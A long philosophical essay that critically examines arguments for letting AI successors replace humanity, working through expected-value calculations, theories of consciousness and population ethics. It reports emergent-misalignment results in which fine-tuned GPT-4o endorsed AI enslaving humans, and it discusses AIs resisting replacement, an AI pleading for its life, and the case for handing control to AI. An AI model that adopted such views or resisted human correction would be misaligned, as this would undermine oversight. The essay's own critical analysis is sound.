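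He argues that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that building intelligent machines would mean they had succeeded. He also asks people to take "the point of view of the universe", from which AI marks the beginning of a fourth great stage. First there was dust, which formed stars. The stars made planets, and the planets gave rise to life. Living things are *replicators*, meaning they can copy themselves without understanding how they work. For example, parents can make an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Now humans are starting to design intelligent beings, which will design others. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he
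 called AI the inevitable next step in the evolution of the universe at a conference.

Modern AI is an odd example of design, since engineers have to run experiments to find out what their networks have learned. They can copy their systems without understanding them very well, so today's AI arguably still belongs to the age of replication by Sutton's own test. Patel similarly worried about great power passing very quickly to beings that people don't fully understand.

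Sidgwick also wrote of "the point of view of the universe", but he used the phrase to say that one person's good matters no more than another's. Sutton uses it to rank stages of cosmic history. The change from stars to planets was enormous, but it was neither good nor bad for anyone until something could feel.

His remaining reasons are about attitude. People can choose to regard AI as their offspring and be proud of it, or as alien and be horrified. Humanity's record is far from perfect, and he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. He also warns against feeling entitled to control the future merely because humans were here first.

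Patel replied that calling successors part of the family doesn't settle much, because the Nazis were human too, and people would be alarmed if the next generation were going to be Nazis. He added that a Russian who disliked the tsar should still have wanted to know what kind of change was coming before supporting a revolution. Both replies are convincing. Sutton asked whether Patel was thinking of humanity as being like the Neanderthals, from whom a new group of people arose. Modern humans, however, are mostly not descended from Neanderthals. They spread into the Neanderthals' territory, interbred with them a little, and were soon the only ones left.

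Patel suggested treating AI as parents treat children, by giving it good values without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on, but then proposed one himself, that change should be voluntary. This condition is humane, but it's hard to see how people could decline a change that he calls inevitable.

Sutton has long been more relaxed than most about letting AI act independently. According to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at a University of Toronto event in 2023 that it might be desirable, even necessary, to give advanced AI autonomy one day. That is compatible with humans flourishing beside it. Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might be good, then feel reassured about whatever kind is likely to happen if nobody prevents it. Sutton's four claims make some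 succession look likely, but they don't address whether the successor would be good.

### Measures of value and the forest

The writer Rudolf Laine criticized this style of argument in 2026. Laine says that people in technology often try to find one scientific quantity behind everything good, and that each candidate becomes absurd when maximized.

Complexity is a common measure of how evolved something is, since brains and societies are complicated. One exact version, *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a thing. By this measure a page of random letters is more complex than a page of Shakespeare, because no program shorter than the page can produce it. Entropy, which is roughly disorder, is greatest when everything is a thin gas. Its opposite, negentropy, is greatest when everything is at absolute zero and nothing moves. Laine suspects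 that intelligence seems to have no such silly maximum only because nobody can define it mathematically, and that a definition would reveal one. Laine thinks potentia avoids the problem only because Faggella made up a new word for it.

*Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, a post on an online forum, questions whether happiness is a safer standard. It points out that few people would be pleased by a universe full of paperclips, even if the machine that made them was "happy". It also describes an electrical switch with positions labeled "pleasure" and "pain", and asks whether anyone would care how it was set. This is a good objection to counting a machine's rewards, but the switch doesn't feel anything, so the example doesn't show that real happiness has the same problem.

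If maximizing a quantity would produce an absurd result, that quantity can't be all that matters, though more of it may still sometimes be better. A successor somewhat more complex than a human, for example, might well have a richer life. But defenders of replacement usually have in mind beings enormously beyond humans, and a rough measure like complexity is least likely to match what people value at that extreme.

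Laine also tells a parable in which someone walking in a forest meets a "forest successionist", who offers to replace the forest with plastic plants and drones that would be greener and have more of everything else a forest has. The walker prefers real plants because they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have bugs living in them. The successionist answers that advanced plastic plants could do all that to a greater degree, and accuses the walker of depriving future generations of "infinitely plantier plants".

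Some readers thought the forest successionist had a point. One replied that a plastic forest would obviously be worse, and described a better one. Its trees would be as big as coast redwoods, with soil and small animals high in their branches, and some would grow peaches or walnuts. There would be fireflies and glowing mushrooms but no ticks, and the bears would never attack people. The reader added that loggers had cut down about 96 percent of the old redwood forest on the West Coast, so the forests people now love are often poor versions of what was there before. The reader would happily replace many of the worse forests, but not every forest, because variety has value.

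This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks forests can't be improved. But the superforest is better because it has more of what the walker wanted, including bugs, and it's easy to imagine the walker being delighted with it, whereas the plastic forest is better only by someone else's measure. Laine's parable is a good argument against successors like the plastic forest, but a poor one against successors that humans would recognize as better after getting to know them.

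The same reader gives the example of an AI companion that, in fifty years, might be so wise, kind and poetic that someone would rather leave the future to it than have children. This wouldn't depend on maximizing anything. But it would be one person's choice about their own descendants, and a poor reason to ask other people to give up having children.

Another reader defended potentia as an open-ended process in which life becomes more complex while respecting people's individuality, rather than a quantity to increase without limit. The reader offered this as their own interpretation, not necessarily Faggella's. On this interpretation, Faggella's project questions whether humans need to be in charge, but doesn't assume that AI should take their place. That may be a sensible ideal, and it has no absurd maximum. But a process that respects people's individuality presumably includes people,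 so this version of potentia gives little support to replacing them.

### Yielding to the next successor

If being surpassed is a reason to step aside, it applies to the successors as well. Sutton expects AIs to design further AIs, and presumably some of these will be better than their makers. Humans would step aside for the first generation of successors, which would then have to step aside for the next, and so on.

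A defender can accept this. Someone who mainly values the process of improvement, as Faggella seems to, may regard every generation as a stepping stone and not find that sad. But the process could be very quick. Suppose the first successors took twenty years to design their betters, and each later generation took half as long as the one before. Ten generations would pass within forty years. Shiller hoped for a perpetual utopia, but under this rule its inhabitants would soon be replaced.

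Gentle replacement would be slow, since letting one generation live out its natural lives might take a century, and better designs would accumulate in the meantime. A defender of replacement would have to choose between removing each generation early and leaving the world, for most of its history, to beings that were already out of date. If it's acceptable for out-of-date successors to stay for a century or two, people may wonder why it isn't acceptable for humans.

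The successors might also refuse to be replaced. Sutton imagines an AI sending copies of itself to learn elsewhere and then taking in what they learned. He warns this could introduce viruses or hidden goals, and that the AI could lose its mind. He assumes the AI would have good reason to guard against being changed into something else, even something that knew more. Humans could say the same about themselves. Laine likewise thinks people may protect their own without first proving that they are the best.

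The philosopher Nicholas Agar gave a more general version of this idea in a 2010 book against radical human enhancement. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, calls it species-relativism. Agar argues that people's values depend on who they are, so they have no reason to want experiences and abilities that would turn them into something else, and nothing obliges them to create beings that will replace them. If he is right, the chain of replacements never starts. His view may rule out too much, since it seems to give an unusually reflective ape a reason to prevent humans from evolving. Hughes, whose support for enhancement Agar criticized, thinks Agar's case is weak against gradual, democratic changes to humans but strong against building completely alien minds.

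Most defenders will probably want to name a stopping point. Someone who wants to increase total well-being has a fairly good one: stop when the gain in well-being from another replacement is smaller than the losses from making it. Physical limits on energy and computing would presumably make the gains run out eventually. But then the reason to yield is the size of the gain, so a defender would have to estimate it instead of pointing out that the successors are more evolved.

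The defender could also say that some level is good enough, so that beings who reach it may stay even if something better comes along. They would then have to explain why humans fall short of that level and couldn't be helped to reach it. The argument from human harm offers a natural explanation of why humans fall short, which is that they do serious harm. A species that did none would have little room for improvement in that respect. This standard would be fairly modest, since successors wouldn't have to be brilliant, complex or full of potentia to meet it. Humanity might come close if it closed its slaughterhouses and stopped fighting wars.

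## Testing the comparison between humans and their successors

Suppose humans produce 100 units of good and 70 of harm in a typical century, for a net value of 30. Successors who turned out as planned would produce 100 units of good and only 10 of harm, for a net value of 90. If these invented figures were right, the comparison step would be true. But the published arguments tend to reach a result like this unfairly. They apply a harsher standard to humans than to successors, leave out most of the other things people could do, and assume that the successors will turn out as planned.

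### Records and specifications

Shiller compares humans as they are, "aggressive, callous, and cruel to each other", with successors as he hopes they will be, "rational, intelligent, deeply caring, loyal, respectful, wise, good-humored, emotionally stable, and eternally healthy". Comparing one group's actual faults with another's hoped-for virtues will probably favor the second group, whether or not it would turn out to be better.

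Humans also have good specifications for how they should behave. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibits torture and slavery, and nearly every religion forbids murder. Someone who knew humanity only from these rules would think people behave better than they do.

The term "worthy successor" also makes the comparison hard to test. By Vox's definition, an AI that people would regret building isn't a worthy successor, so it can't count as evidence against the plan to build one. Dietrich similarly asks for machines that "implement only what is good about humanity", which leaves little room for finding out that they are worse than humans.

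A defender can fairly reply that successors don't exist yet, so nobody can judge them by their record. People do approve bridges before they are built, but engineers can rely on the record of thousands of similar bridges. New drugs are a better comparison because each differs more from what came before. Only about one in ten of the drugs that seem promising enough to enter human trials reaches the market.

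The best way to fix the comparison is to name a successor that already exists. A reader who commented on *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, Laine's essay with the plastic forest, gives the example of replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. This improves the comparison because the model has a track record, which is rather good. It was polite and helpful in a vast number of conversations.

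But most humans are also polite during a work call. Claude 3 Opus never had to divide up land or run a police force, and its makers could switch it off, whereas the worst parts of the human record come from people who had armies. Eight billion copies of one model would also share its flaws. If the model overlooked the suffering of fish, for example, no dissenting minority would point this out.

A defender could instead compare ideal humans with ideal successors. Humans who had stopped waging war and closed the slaughterhouses might also produce 100 units of good and 10 of harm, in which case the comparison would give no reason to replace them.

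### Human harms and successors' goods

Comparing the 70 units of human harm with the successors' 100 units of good gives a gap of 170 units, but the gap between their net values, 30 for humans and 90 for the successors, is only 60. Nobody makes the comparison quite this crudely, but Dietrich comes close. He says that depravity outweighs human achievements such as art and science, then uses those same achievements as reasons to build the machines.

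Shiller does something similar. He writes that artificial creatures could fall in love, feel exquisite joy and see the beauty of a theorem. Humans already do all of these things, so this passage is also the warmest description of human life in his paper. When he describes humans themselves, he writes about joint pain and bad decisions.

The harms that successors would do get much less attention. Dietrich expects some machines to be bad but mentions them only in a parenthesis. If just one in 1,000 were bad, a population of ten billion would include ten million bad machines, each perhaps more capable than any human criminal.

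Making the successors could also do harm. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe two dangers that AI developers should avoid: creating AI systems that threaten humanity, and mistreating AI systems that deserve moral consideration. If it took a million attempts to build a happy successor, some of the earlier systems might be conscious and miserable. That suffering would count against the plan to replace humanity, even though humans would have caused it.

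A defender can easily repair this fault by counting goods and harms on both sides. With the figures above, the successors are still 60 units ahead, though their lead is smaller than under the unfair accounting.

### The alternatives left out

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes test questions about whether a greater civilization should come before humanity. One is whether humanity or the Trisolarans, the advanced aliens in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, should have priority in survival. Another is whether a safe life under a greater power's rule is better than a free but precarious one. Either-or choices may be useful in a test, but anyone who had to decide would want to know whether life could be both safe and free.

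Influential people have seriously offered similar choices. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes a 2017 blog post in which Altman, who runs OpenAI, guesses that humans will either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or merge with it. The article takes both options to mean the end of the human species. That may be too strong, since Altman counts becoming close friends with a chatbot as a form of merging, and someone could do that while remaining entirely human. But Altman leaves out the possibility that AI remains a tool, which Brad Carson raised at the Worthy Successor symposium. The AI builder whom Teslo met compared rule by AI only with everyone dying, which would make almost any alternative look good.

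A fair comparison would include at least reform, enhancement, coexistence and delay. Shiller does discuss enhancement and would let a few humans stay. Torres points out that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successors because they would rather transform themselves.

Delay may be the strongest alternative, although defenders discuss it least. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and should mostly work on that first. Kulveit thinks that if a wiser humanity then chose to hand over the world after some reflection, this would be very different from losing it through blind competition. He also warns that replacement might irreversibly destroy things whose value nobody yet understands.

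A numerical example shows how much waiting could be worth. Suppose that humans produce 30 units of value per century, good successors produce 90, and bad ones produce none. Suppose also that successors have an even chance of being good and that the replacement is irreversible. Over ten centuries, keeping humans yields 300 units, and replacing them at once yields an expected 450. If people instead wait a century and learn in that time whether the successors would be good, they get 30 units while waiting, then either 810 from good successors over the remaining nine centuries or 270 from keeping humanity. The expected total is 570. It would still be about 500 if their tests caught only half of the bad cases. If the successors were certain to be good, waiting would reduce the total by only 60 units, from 900 to 840.

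Coexistence does less well than replacement in this kind of calculation. If successors used half the world's resources and had an even chance of turning out well, the mixed world would be worth 37.5 units a century, compared with 30 for humans alone and 45 for successors alone. Splitting resources between two options never gives a higher expected total than putting everything into the better one. But if the successors turned out badly, humans who were still around might do something about it.

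A defender's best reply is that these alternatives aren't available. The fixity step is supposed to rule out reform. Altman argues that two species that both want dominance will come into conflict, which would rule out coexistence. Competition might rule out delay. Kulveit quotes Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who wrote of automation that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start it.

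They may be right about automation. But if people can't delay it because rival companies are racing one another, those companies will also build the successors, and build them in a hurry. That makes it less likely that the successors will be the wise and loyal beings Shiller describes.

### A good succession and the one people would get

Philosophers call it a *motte and bailey* when someone wants people to believe a bold claim (the bailey) but retreats to a modest, easily defended one (the motte) when challenged. The terms come from a kind of medieval castle, where people wanted to live in the pleasant courtyard, or bailey, and retreated to the fortified mound, or motte, when attacked.

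Kulveit's complaint about successionists fits this pattern. Their motte is that some form of succession might be good, and their bailey is that the form people are likely to get is good. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

Shiller's official thesis keeps to the more defensible claim, because it applies only once people can design creatures whose lives are much better than human lives. He assumes that they will be able to. In his conclusion, he calls this a possibility that people "cannot ignore", and a few lines later he writes that they must "merely" have the grace to step aside, which leaves out the hardest part of the plan, designing the creatures.

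Shiller also says there is "something selfish" about the fear that creatures smarter than humans may be difficult to predict and control. Some of that fear surely is selfish, but his argument assumes that designers can choose whether their creatures are kind or cruel, and they can't if they can't predict what the creatures will do. A person who didn't mind dying could still worry that the successors would be miserable or torture one another.

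Dietrich calls the prospects for building good machines "modestly high". His main reason is *computationalism*, the theory that thinking is a kind of computation. If the theory is true, it should be possible to build a mind out of a computer, but it doesn't follow that anyone will build a good one.

A defender can repair this fault in two ways. The first is to claim only that people should step aside if they knew the successors would be wonderful. That may be true, but it doesn't guide anyone who lacks that knowledge. The second is to estimate the chance that the successors would be wonderful and ask whether it is high enough.

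### How high the chance of success must be

Suppose first that failure is worth 0, because the successors feel nothing or soon break down. If the chance of success is *p*, replacement has an expected value of 90*p*. This is more than the 30 units humans produce now only if *p* is above 1/3. If reform could cut human harm from 70 to 40, humans would produce 60 units, and *p* would have to be above 2/3.

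Failure could also be worse than nothing. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) mentions the fear of an "explosion of suffering" in artificial minds. If humans are worth *H* and failure is worth *f*, replacement has the higher expected value only when the probability of success, *p*, is greater than (*H* − *f*) / (90 − *f*).

| Value of failure | Chance needed to beat humans as they are (30) | Chance needed to beat reformed humans (60) |
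|---|---|---|
| +20 | 14% | 57% |
| 0 | 33% | 67% |
| −30 | 50% | 75% |
| −90 | 67% | 83% |
| −900 | 94% | 97% |

The top row is there because some people think even failed successors would be worth something. Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that an AI's wish for a paperclip is not obviously less worthy than a person's wish for a luxury wristwatch. If the AI matters morally, fulfilling either wish satisfies a being that matters morally. So a world of AIs with odd goals might contain plenty of value by accident.

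A critic who commented on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that nearly all the value in the future would come from beings who deliberately tried to create it, and very little would be a side effect of economic activity. That seems right on a cosmic scale, since a civilization that set out to create good lives would presumably create far more of them than one that set out to make paperclips. But the numbers here are on a human scale, and few humans try to maximize the value of the universe either. Barnett's argument is a good reason not to assume that failure would have exactly zero value.

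The table may still favor replacement too much, because its figure of 100 for human goods is too low if it leaves out ordinary pleasures such as friendship and good food, as Todd May did. Suppose that goods are 300 for both humans and successors. Humans are then worth 230 and successful successors 290. The successors are still 60 units ahead, but if failure is worth 0, replacement needs a 79 percent chance of success instead of 33 percent, because people would have much more to lose.

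Success also requires several things to go right. Suppose the successors have a 70 percent chance of being conscious, a 70 percent chance of having good values if they are conscious, and a 70 percent chance of living good lives if both are true. The chance of all three is 34 percent, which is barely enough to justify replacing humans as they are when failure is worth 0. For replacement to be better than keeping reformed humans, each chance would have to be about 87 percent.

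### A thousand times as many successors

A defender could lower these thresholds by assuming that success would be worth more. Digital successors might far outnumber humans. If there were 1,000 times as many, success would be worth 90,000 units. If failure is still worth 0, replacement beats keeping humans as they are when its chance of success is above 1 in 3,000, and beats reforming them when it is above 1 in 1,500. Even someone who thought the plan would almost certainly fail might then have to support it.

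But human harm now contributes almost nothing to the argument. If humans did no harm at all, they would be worth 100 units, and the chance of success would need to be only 1 in 900. If the successors also had every human vice, and so were worth 30,000 units rather than 90,000, they would still beat perfectly harmless humans at any chance above 1 in 300. On this version of the argument, a vast population of beings who murdered one another and kept battery farms would have a very strong claim to replace a small population of harmless people. Someone may be willing to accept that, but they shouldn't cite atrocities like Genghis Khan's as a reason for it.

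A larger population also makes bad outcomes worse. If an ordinary population of failed successors would be worth −30, one 1,000 times larger would be worth −30,000. The chance of success would then have to be slightly above 1/4, instead of 1 in 3,000. If each failure were as bad as each success was good, the chance would have to be slightly above 1/2. Tiny probabilities were enough only because the calculation multiplied the value of success by 1,000 and kept the value of failure at 0.

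The comparison is also unfair if only the successors can expand. If the same resources could support 100 times as many humans, for instance on other planets, humanity would be worth 3,000 units, and the threshold would be 1 in 30, counting failure as 0. That is still low, but 100 times higher than when only the successors could expand.

*Eigenism* would block the thousandfold gain if the successors were all alike, because under its account copies share the credit for whatever they have in common. But this would presumably also make a billion copies of a person in agony only a little worse than one, which is hard to believe, since most people wouldn't think their own pain mattered less because somebody else had an identical one.

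### Whether the successors would feel anything

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 specialists in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields, whose median estimate was a 90 percent chance that computers could in principle have subjective experience. But it is easier to defend the claim that machines could be conscious than the claim that particular machines are, and people would need to know whether the second claim was true of their successors before handing the world to them.

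Much of the disagreement is between two theories. According to *computational functionalism*, a system is conscious if it performs the right kind of computation, whatever it is made of. According to *biological naturalism*, only the right kind of living system can be conscious. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) warns that the two sides may never resolve their disagreement unless they agree on what would count as evidence. It suggests using biology as a guide to which kinds of information processing matter for consciousness, so that the theories could be partly compatible.

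Resolving that dispute might not settle whether machines could be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a functionalist can deny that computers with today's kind of hardware could ever be conscious, while someone who rejects functionalism can think that digital systems with suitable hardware could be. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a person can reject consciousness in today's language models without rejecting artificial consciousness in principle.

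Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, do reject it. They imagine a shortage of resources that forces someone to unplug either an AI that begs for its life or a premature baby's incubator. They would unplug the AI, because they think it is "at best a functional mimic" of a conscious being. Most people would probably make the same choice, but perhaps only because they are sure the baby is conscious. Bekkers and Ciaunica base theirs on the view that experience is fundamental to reality and that only living, self-maintaining bodies can be individual subjects of it. They concede that the evidence alone can't show which view of reality is correct. If theirs is, though, every purely digital successor would be a failure.

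Shiller and his colleagues built a model that weighs many such theories together. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* reports percentages, which depend on an arbitrary starting figure, and also how far the evidence should change a person's odds. The evidence multiplied the odds of consciousness by 0.43 for the language models of 2024, so someone who began at 50 percent would end at about 30 percent. It multiplied the odds by 4.6 for chickens, 28 for humans, and 0.05 for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

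These numbers are shaky because only two experts assessed chickens in the surveys behind them, and later machines may score higher. But the model's results are awkward for the argument from human harm. Of its 13 views of consciousness, the two most favorable to language models, which emphasize complex thinking and humanlike behavior, were among the least favorable to chickens. Chickens did best on the views that emphasize biology and control of a body, on which language models did badly. Most of the harm that an average person causes is to animals, chiefly chickens, so the views on which that harm is worst tend to be those on which a digital successor is least likely to feel anything.

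A defender can escape this tension by holding that chickens and future machines are both conscious. A machine with a robot body might also come closer than a chatbot to meeting the biological views' criteria for consciousness. Biological successors would avoid most of the problem, but they would need food, so there probably couldn't be 1,000 times as many of them as there are humans.

According to *global workspace theory*, a mind is conscious of the information it makes widely available for reasoning and speech. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of patterns inside its model Claude that work somewhat like this. Claude can report what these patterns represent when asked what it is thinking about, and can change them on request. It is much less able to report the rest of its processing. This doesn't show that Claude feels anything, but it should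 make a person who accepts the theory think it more likely that Claude does.

The patterns also emerged during training without anyone designing them. Shiller assumes that people will be able to choose whether to make artificial minds conscious. If structures linked to consciousness can appear unplanned, developers might create conscious beings by accident or fail to create them when they try.

If the successors were conscious, replacing humanity could turn out better or worse than if they were not. Suppose that conscious successors are worth 90 if they have good lives and −90 if they have bad ones, while unconscious successors are worth 0. If bad lives are more likely than good ones, a higher chance of consciousness lowers the expected value of replacement. Advocates of replacement therefore need some assurance about how the successors would live and what they would want.

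### Whether they would want what their makers intended

Developers already train AI systems to be helpful and honest, and the systems mostly are. This supports Dietrich's argument more strongly than he could have expected in 2007. A language model can give sensible advice about a quarrel with a neighbor, even though nobody programmed a moral theory into it.

But training can also change a model in ways that nobody intended. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave alarming answers about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. Training didn't have this effect when the examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a class.

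The researchers chose bad examples on purpose, so this doesn't show that ordinary training produces would-be tyrants. They also noticed the problem by asking a few questions. But they had only trained the model to write bad code, and it isn't obvious beforehand that this would give it opinions about enslaving people. Someone designing humanity's successors would want to predict such effects, including those that a few questions wouldn't reveal.

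*Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) argues that general intelligence tends to undermine the species that has it, and that an artificial mind able to act in the world would face the same problem. It calls the hope of designing AI differently optimism rather than argument unless there is a principled account of how to separate the benefits of intelligence from its risks. This is a fair criticism of Shiller's assumption about vices. But humans are the only known species with this kind of intelligence, and they haven't gone extinct yet, so there is little evidence for a general rule.

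Efforts to make successors safe might also harm them. Bradley and Saad argue that if AI systems deserve moral consideration, it will be very hard to treat them well while making sure they don't threaten humanity. Developers might want to confine a new system, test it with deceptive scenarios and rewrite its values when it failed. If the system were conscious, that would be a terrible way to treat it. If developers skipped these steps out of kindness, they would know much less about the successors that would replace humanity.

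The makers of most products can fix faults that appear after release. Humans could do the same for successors during a gradual replacement, which is a good reason to prefer a slow one. Once humans were gone, the successors would have to notice and correct their own bad values, which they might not do if they liked those values.

### Uncertain human futures

A defender of replacement can reply that humanity's future is uncertain too. Nobody knows what people will value in 300 years, any more than Genghis Khan could have predicted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Parents can't choose their children's values either, yet few people think this is a reason not to have children. So it would be unfair to demand a guarantee about successors' values.

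A fair comparison should use the whole range of human futures, but uncertainty about them doesn't always make the human option worse. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that humans reform and are worth 60 units, a 50 percent chance that they carry on at 30, and a 25 percent chance that they die out and are worth 0. The average is 30, the same as if they were certain to carry on. If successful replacement is worth 90 units and failed replacement 0, replacement has a higher expected value only if its chance of success is above 1/3.

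The reply helps only if human futures look bad on average. If humans were equally likely to carry on as they are or to destroy themselves soon, their future would be worth only 15 units, and the threshold would fall to 1/6. Someone who expects a nuclear war within a few decades might reasonably accept those odds. But the same war could also interrupt a gradual replacement.

There is also much more evidence about human children than about artificial successors. Parents have been raising children for thousands of generations, and the results vary within fairly well-known limits. When a generation turns out badly, its parents and children can resist it. Nobody has yet raised a generation of artificial successors, and they might vary much less than humans do, or much more.

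Some of the danger to humans comes from AI. If people are likely to destroy themselves by building powerful AI carelessly, human futures are worth less on average. But careless builders would also be less likely to produce good successors, and building more slowly would improve the prospects of both humans and successors.

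## Whether a better outcome gives a reason to end humanity

Suppose the successors are conscious, kind and happy, and their world would be better than one with humans in it. They could replace humanity in two ways. In *displacement*, they take the land and resources that humans need, forcing them out until none are left. In *childlessness*, people freely stop having children and die of old age while the successors carry on. Both lead to the same flourishing world within a couple of centuries. Almost everyone would find displacement monstrous, but many people would find childlessness merely sad. So most people care about something besides how good the final outcome is.

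### Three views about extinction

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, describes a disagreement about how the death of the last human affects how bad a catastrophe is. Nearly everyone agrees that the catastrophe gets worse as more people die. On what Torres calls an *equivalence view*, it gets no worse after the last death, because extinction is bad only through the suffering and early deaths it involves. On a *further-loss view*, it suddenly gets worse at that point, because the absence of humanity is a loss in its own right. On a *pro-extinctionist view*, the deaths were terrible, but the situation improves once humanity is gone.

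Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, objects that Torres never makes clear why these should be the three main positions. The objection is fair, and two of the three need dividing further when we consider successors, but the classification still helps to sort out the two cases.

| View | Displacement | Childlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
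| Further loss of total well-being | Better overall if the successors gain enough | Better |
| Further loss of humanity itself | Very bad, and a loss afterward too | A loss |
| Pro-extinctionist, wanting no conscious life | Very bad on the way, and conscious successors are a new harm | Good that humans end, bad that conscious successors carry on |
| Pro-extinctionist, wanting happier beings | Better afterward, but most would forbid the means | Good |

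An equivalence view gives reasons not to harm people, but no further reason to keep humanity in existence. Someone who holds it will condemn displacement because it harms its victims, and would condemn it almost as strongly if a few humans survived. If humanity ended because people stopped having children, they would find nothing to regret in that, though this doesn't give them a reason to recommend it.

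How well a further-loss view defends humanity depends on what the loss is. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another 10 million years. If each life were worth 50 units, the loss of them all would be 25,000 trillion units. If the same resources could instead support twice as many successors, with lives worth 90 units each, the successors' lives would be worth 90,000 trillion units. On the total view, keeping the humans would then be a huge loss. Someone who is terrified of human extinction because it could leave the universe empty can therefore still favor replacing humans.

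Other further-loss views give a stronger reason against replacing humanity. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo reports that several theorists have recently claimed that extinction is bad partly because humanity itself has value, which happy successors might not replace.

The pro-extinctionists Benatar and Shiller could both welcome the peaceful death of the last human, but they disagree about whether conscious successors should follow. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, quotes Benatar's view that it would be better if there were no more people "and indeed no more conscious life". On this view, any conscious successors would be new victims. Shiller, by contrast, wants humans to make way so that there can be more happy beings.

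People also mean different things by "human extinction". In an article for Salon (2023), Torres distinguishes *terminal extinction*, in which Homo sapiens dies out forever, from *final extinction*, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Displacement and childlessness would both be terminal but not final extinction. Many futurists define humanity broadly enough to include its successors, so they would not count either case as human extinction.

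Torres counts people who want posthuman successors as pro-extinctionists, on the grounds that humans and posthumans would fail to coexist. But someone who wrongly expects the two to live happily side by side is mistaken about the future, and need not think that humanity's absence would be better. Torres is right, though, that a listener learns very little from the statement "I oppose human extinction."

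### From "better" to "ought"

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, shows that much depends on a close connection between which outcome is better and which choice is right. Someone who accepts both that connection and Benatar's values has to conclude that choosing extinction is obligatory and choosing survival is wrong, even if the future people would have been happy and would have made nobody else worse off. Combined with the total view instead, the same connection makes replacement obligatory.

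Ordinary life casts some doubt on the link between an outcome being better and our having a reason to bring it about. Roberts mentions not having had a third child despite being able to. If that child would have been happy, the total view implies that the world would have been better with the child in it, but few people would say that the parents did anything wrong.

The action step is more limited. It applies only when the burden on people is small, so it does not cover displacement. Childlessness might be a small burden for people who never wanted children, but for a couple who badly want them, it could be the biggest sacrifice of their lives. The step would then give some people much stronger reasons than others, and some people no reason at all.

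### Successors who don't exist yet

The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the person-affecting outlook in a slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, successors who are never created miss out on nothing, so even a small sacrifice to create them would benefit no one. The action step, from a better outcome to a reason to end humanity, therefore fails.

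But this defense becomes much weaker once the successors exist. They would then have interests of their own, and more land or electricity might make their lives better. If ten billion existing successors would each gain 10 units from humanity's gradual disappearance, the total would be 100 billion units for beings whose happiness matters under Narveson's slogan. Anyone who relies on a person-affecting view should therefore object before anyone builds the successors.

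In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues that every person-affecting view has trouble with choices about who will exist. If someone must create either Amy, with a barely good life worth 1, or Bobby, with a wonderful life worth 100, *narrow* person-affecting views permit either choice, while *wide* ones require creating Bobby. Neither kind requires creating a happy person when the alternative is to create nobody.

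If Amy is human and Bobby is a successor, the wide view favors Bobby. A couple could still remain childless, but if they were going to have a child and everything else were equal, they would have to have the artificial one, which is roughly what Shiller recommends. Only a narrow view leaves them free to choose the human child.

Thornley's objection to narrow views adds a third option, which is to create both Amy and Bobby with lives worth 10. Humans and successors who had to share scarce resources might end up like this. Each possible verdict is awkward:

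- If it is still permissible to create Amy alone, people may leave her at 1 when they could have given her 10 and given Bobby a good life too.
- If it is permissible to create both, people may cut Bobby's life from 100 to 10 just to add Amy's mediocre one.
- If the only permissible choice is to create Bobby alone, then an option that nobody should take has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was fine before.

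Thornley compares the last verdict to an old story about a diner who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry.

Wide views have trouble with sequences of choices. Suppose a couple decline to make a successor this year and have a human child next year. Each choice looks permissible by itself, but together they have the same result as a single choice to create the human instead of the successor, which a wide view would forbid. Thornley thinks it shouldn't matter whether people make such a choice by pulling one lever or two. Gradual replacement would involve billions of these choices over a century or more, so what a wide view permits might depend on how people happened to divide them up.

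Thornley concludes that people are required to create happy people when all else is equal, and that this probably strengthens the case for preventing extinction. It does if the alternative is an empty planet, but if happy successors would take humanity's place, the same duty may favor them. These difficulties therefore weaken any defense of humanity that relies on a person-affecting view, and the view Thornley offers instead may protect humans less.

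### What living people could reject

*Contractualists* think an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. They usually compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up, so a billion tiny benefits can't outweigh one person's terrible loss. On this view, the number of successors who would benefit does much less to justify ending humanity.

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. Extinction would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize people. Finneron-Burns argues that a contractualist can count only the last two, which are harms to existing people.

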